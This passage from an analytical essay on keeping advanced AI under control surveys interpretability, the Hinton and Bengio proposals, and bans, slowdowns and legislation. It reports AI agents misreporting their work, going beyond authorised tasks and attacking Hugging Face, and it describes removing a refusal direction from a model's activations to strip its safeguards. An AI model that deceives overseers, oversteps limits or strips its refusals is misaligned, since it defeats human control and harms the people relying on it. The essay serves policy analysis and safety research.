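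This partly supports Amodei's case for interpretability, since clearer evidence is harder to ignore. But clearer evidence wouldn't have removed the pressure from competitors. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and promises to follow stricter standards where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Anthropic also says third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

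OpenAI did act on a warning seven months later. On 28 September it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. It did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It was better at persisting with difficult tasks, though, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits.

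So a company can give up a planned release because of what it learns, and in this case the reports mention only what the model did in tests, not readings of its activations. But OpenAI had unusually good reasons to act. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, and the company was already under scrutiny for the summer's break-ins. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and within about two months outsiders were testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A pause in all training of more powerful models, which Anthropic's old pledge could have required, would have been a much bigger sacrifice. The two cases suggest that companies act on clear warnings when the sacrifice is fairly small, not that OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic. Nobody has yet seen how a company responds to a clear warning when the sacrifice is larger.

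The number of companies matters too. If each of five developers would heed a serious warning 90% of the time, and they decided independently, all five would heed it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Real companies watch each other, so if one stops, the rest may find it easier to stop too, or more profitable to continue.

### Who else can use the knowledge

Knowing how models work can also help developers make them more capable. For example, the method that removed bad demonstrations produced better robots, which learned from 33% of the data. In the chess study, the early version of AlphaZero practised briefly on a small set of examples of chess concepts, and learned those concepts as well as it otherwise would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Orgad and colleagues count faster design of new AI models as a benefit of interpretability. Segerie counts it as a danger, and says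 that research on induction heads, parts of a network that continue repeated patterns, had already led to better designs.

This side effect seems to have been small so far. Orgad and colleagues cite a study that found that most papers citing interpretability research don't credit it with changes to how models are built or trained. The effect could still matter for Amodei's hope that interpretability will mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Research that brought a reliable scan forward by a year and dangerous systems forward by two months would gain ten months, but it would lose ten months if those figures were reversed. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

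The same knowledge can be used to attack safeguards. Pierucci and colleagues mention a study that found a direction in models' activations associated with refusing requests. Strengthening it made the models refuse more, and removing it made them refuse much less. Anyone who has a model's weights can use this finding to strip out its refusals. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep some results to themselves, as Segerie recommends, but secrecy leaves the knowledge with the companies that already have the most powerful models.

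A company that could reliably read and steer a superintelligence would have control of it, but everyone else might not. Anthropic calls for industry-wide restrictions on what employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with AI that can automate research. Park points out that a few private firms build and study the most capable systems, with limited access for outsiders, and argues for public institutions that can evaluate those systems independently. Better interpretability tools would make such institutions more effective, but the companies might still not let outsiders use the tools.

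### What understanding needs beside it

When OpenAI's agents were misusing its software store in June, the staff on call saw no need to stop the run. Even if they had been able to read exactly what the agents were trying to do, to control them they would still have needed the authority and willingness to stop the run, and a sandbox that contained the agents until they did. OpenAI would then have needed a way to train the behaviour out, and evidence that it was gone and not just harder to detect.

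With a system much more capable than those agents, stopping one run at one company wouldn't be enough. The same limits would have to bind other developers, or one of them could build the system anyway. People outside the companies would also need to see the evidence and be able to overrule a decision to continue. Otherwise, even if a company could control its AI, everyone else would have to trust the company.

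## What could protect people if control cannot be kept?

Most safeguards rely on people being able to stop an AI system when they see a reason to. Hinton doubts that people will keep this ability, because he doesn't expect them to outwit systems much smarter than themselves. If he is right, people's safety will depend on how such systems behave when nobody can overrule them, or on people holding off on building them.

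### Maternal instincts

Hinton wants developers to give AI systems "maternal instincts", so that they care about people even after they become more powerful. He presented this idea on 12 August 2025 at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, where he said that AI companies' efforts to keep people dominant over AI would fail because much smarter systems would find ways round the rules. According to the Greek news site Madata, he expected such systems to manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. BetaKit reports that in a 2026 talk in Toronto he urged the industry "to think of AIs as our mothers and us as the babies" and to stop treating superintelligent AI as an executive assistant.

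He prefers care to obedience because obedience doesn't protect people once a system can ignore its orders, whereas a system that cared about them would still have a reason to treat them well. He also argues that the care would last. A superintelligent system might be able to rewrite itself, but one that cared about people mostly wouldn't remove that instinct, because it wouldn't want them to die.

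Omohundro's argument that a system will protect its goals is used here for a good goal, but it applies equally to a bad one. If training produced a system that cared only about something close to human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are, the system would have the same reason to resist correction. Developers would therefore have to get the goal right while they could still change it. Hinton seems to accept this. Egan reports that he told CNN people might manage to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control".

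Nobody has shown how to make an AI system care about people. Developers would need to train it to care about people's actual welfare rather than their approval, and to keep doing so in situations unlike its training. Rewarding approval has already led chatbots to flatter users and sometimes to confirm dangerous beliefs. Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to carry out his idea, and in Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), which covers his return to the idea in October, notes that researchers have no reliable method.

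Zenodelic.ai says in a press release, *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026), that it has a method. The design, by Sean Webb, would give a language model a map of its "self" and attach human welfare to it strongly enough to outweigh the system's own survival. The company said the design was ready for testing on Claude Mythos, but did not say it had passed such a test. The release also cites Anthropic research that found patterns resembling emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they influenced behaviour such as blackmail and flattery. If those findings hold, developers may be able to work with such patterns, but influencing a model's behaviour is still far from giving it a lasting commitment to human welfare.

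Fei-Fei Li objects to Hinton's aim of building a maternal AI. In August 2025 she told CNN that he had framed the problem the wrong way, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto somewhat supports her objection, since it described a maternal AI as wanting people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". People might live well under such a system, but only at its discretion. Hinton could answer that the only alternative to a superintelligence that cares about people is one that doesn't, but that is true only if people can't decide against building superintelligence at all.

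Mothers also favour their own children. When people's interests conflicted, an AI system that cared about people in general would have to choose whose to favour, and its developers would have influenced that choice, whether or not they meant to. Hinton expects caring systems to protect people from rogue ones, so the caring systems would have to be at least as powerful.

People would struggle to verify that a system cared about them without understanding how it works. As long as they can switch it off, a system that only benefits from seeming to care may behave exactly like one that does care. Asking the system wouldn't show which it is unless researchers could get it to report what it actually represents as true, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge. So Hinton's proposal depends heavily on premise 4, that people can't tell whether a system is safe without knowing how it works inside.

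### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, would rather build a system that has no goals. His nonprofit, LawZero, calls this design Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difference between predicting what an agent will do and being an agent. A seismologist, for example, can forecast an earthquake without wanting it to happen. Language models blur this difference because they learn to imitate people who have goals, and developers then reward them for getting results.

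The proposed predictor would learn from data labelled as either fact or statement. Measurements, proven theorems and program outputs would count as facts, and nearly everything else would count only as something somebody said. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would be labelled as a statement made by the Flat Earth Society in 2025. The predictor would have to explain why the society said this, and one possible explanation would be that the claim is true. Similarly, the predictor would treat a plea not to be switched off as evidence about whoever made it, rather than as text to imitate.

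Its answers should approach a Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

which is the probability of y given x, after updating a broad set of initial beliefs P₀ on a fixed dataset Dₙ. Training would reward the predictor only for getting closer to this target, and never for what happened after somebody used a prediction. Developers couldn't even choose between versions by checking whose forecasts came true after release. A predictor that influenced the world to make its forecasts come true would therefore gain nothing by it in training.

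The predictor wouldn't act, but it could guard against agents that do. Before an agent carried out an action, ordinary software would ask the predictor how likely a particular harm was if the action went ahead (p₁) and if it didn't (p₀). The software would block the action if

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. If an action raised the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the left side would be about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would stop it. Everything then depends on those two probabilities. A predictor that knew much less about hacking than the agent might see no harm in a dangerous command.

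It might also underestimate harm because it had somehow acquired a goal after all. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because a serious plot would need many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot had ten steps, and random errors would let each step through 1 time in 100. If the errors were independent, all ten would get through 1 time in 10²⁰. The paper's main theorem puts a limit on the danger:

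probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors that score about equally well in training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality from their assumptions, but they only argue that both numbers are small. A predictor with a hidden goal would make all ten errors for the same reason, so we could not find the chance of all ten by multiplying their separate chances. They reply that such predictors are rare at every level of accuracy and that the training signal does not favour them. That seems plausible, but it is the claim that most needs an experiment.

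The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, malicious instructions hidden in questions, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The paper sets requirements for labelling the data but gives no finished algorithm, and it calls for training the predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. AI companies make money from agents, so they have little commercial reason to start again with a system that doesn't act.

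Still, this is a serious challenge to premise 4. People would trust the predictor because they knew how it had learned, not because they could read its weights. The challenge is incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might contain beliefs that are never stated in its output.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Both designs need years of work, and many researchers think nobody should build superintelligence in the meantime. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Hinton and Bengio signed. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and BetaKit's *Canadian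 AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* lists supporters as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Stuart Russell denied it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The difference matters little at first, but it matters a great deal if nobody ever meets the conditions for lifting the prohibition. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can prove AI controllable, the prohibition might well be permanent.

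Experts disagree about the basic premises, so consensus could take decades even if someone found a safe method soon. Experts could also agree too early and be wrong. The public isn't close to consenting either. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

A ban on superintelligence would be hard to write into law, because developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent one in September 2026, in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The act would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House bill covers systems trained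 with at least 10²⁵ operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4 needed about twice that in 2023, so the pause would affect every leading developer. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause. As described, this might prevent a developer from retraining a model to fix a newly discovered fault.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is also broad. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could already get into secured systems. Depending on how the criteria combine, a ban on future systems might also cover some that exist now.

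Hinton signed a call for a prohibition, but he isn't counting on one. He told his Toronto audience that more powerful AI was inevitable because it is so useful. His maternal proposal is therefore best read as a plan for what to do if there is no prohibition.

### Slowing down

Others want the option to slow AI development without stopping it. In July 2026 employees of the biggest AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, and that they didn't want a pause.

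John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the letter, said it helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate as AI speeds up AI research. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes him as also wanting companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government gets involved. Common knowledge can matter a lot, since a company that would slow down if its rivals did may carry on only because it expects them to. If all of them learn that the others feel the same way, they can agree to slow down together. But if each would prefer to race ahead while the others slowed, a letter won't be enough, and somebody will have to enforce the agreement.

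Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match it. Evaluators can help enforce an agreement by checking whether a company is keeping to it, but they don't slow progress themselves.

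President Trump refuses to slow AI down mainly because of China. In May 2026 he put off signing an executive order on AI, saying he didn't want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the draft the night before. According to AP, Trump also sees AI as driving the stock market.

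If nobody can control superintelligence, building it first is no advantage, and the United States and China have the same interest in waiting. Competition with China is the strongest reason against slowing down, since a country that slows alone may lose its influence over what happens next. But that reason depends on the "dominance" camp's belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it.

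Jensen Huang gave Ezra Klein a different reason, that nobody helps society by spreading fear and that people should be more mature and scientific and go by the evidence, Ajker Patrika reports. That advice is sensible for most risks, because people can learn from the first accident. It helps less with a loss of control, where the decisive evidence might come too late to use. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton said in the Guardian interview quoted by Constantin.

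According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay is a good example of restraint by one company, but we can't infer from it what Meta would do if waiting meant falling far behind its rivals.

### Proving safety first

Regulating AI like medicines could make restraint compulsory. Mint reports that Hinton wants independent bodies to assess highly advanced AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses drugs. He says regulation shouldn't stop people from getting rich, but should make sure they do it by developing things that help people.

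A rule for AI like the one for drugs would mainly shift the burden of proof to developers. A drug company can't sell a drug if its test results are ambiguous. When Anthropic's tests of biological risk gave ambiguous results, the company carried on with extra precautions. Under the new rule, a developer would have to wait until it had a convincing case for safety. The rule would still depend on reliable tests, which evaluation awareness can undermine.

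Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. During a test, copies of an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter about the stage before release. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. They also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and say that voluntary promises aren't enough.

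LeCun didn't sign, and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they described some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Containment standards make sense on either view, because better engineering would have prevented much of the damage regardless of the agents' goals. But these standards protect people only while a model stays contained, and companies build these models to connect them to other systems.

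### What governments have done

Governments have made many declarations about AI but required little so far. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Hinton, asked them to agree on binding "red lines" by the end of 2026. The signatories wanted to prohibit, for example, AI that copies itself without human involvement (Jackson, 2025, *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*). A year later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

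The most detailed text so far is the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine countries signed it, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to install ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, the stage at which the summer's attacks happened. But the declaration sets no penalties, and the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign it.

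Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His timetable suggests that governments will miss the "red lines" deadline. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the EU's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

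In the United States, the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June set up voluntary reviews. It expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026), although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September is also voluntary.

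Congress could go further. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because it covers internal use, it would reach research models that approval before release would miss. But the government would have to identify the danger, whereas drug-style approval would require the developer to show that its product was safe. Another bill would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also discussed letting the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws.

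None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP found no clear agreement on which ideas should go into a final bill. Trump could veto any bill they passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, so a law forcing AI companies to slow down would need either his signature or many Republican votes.
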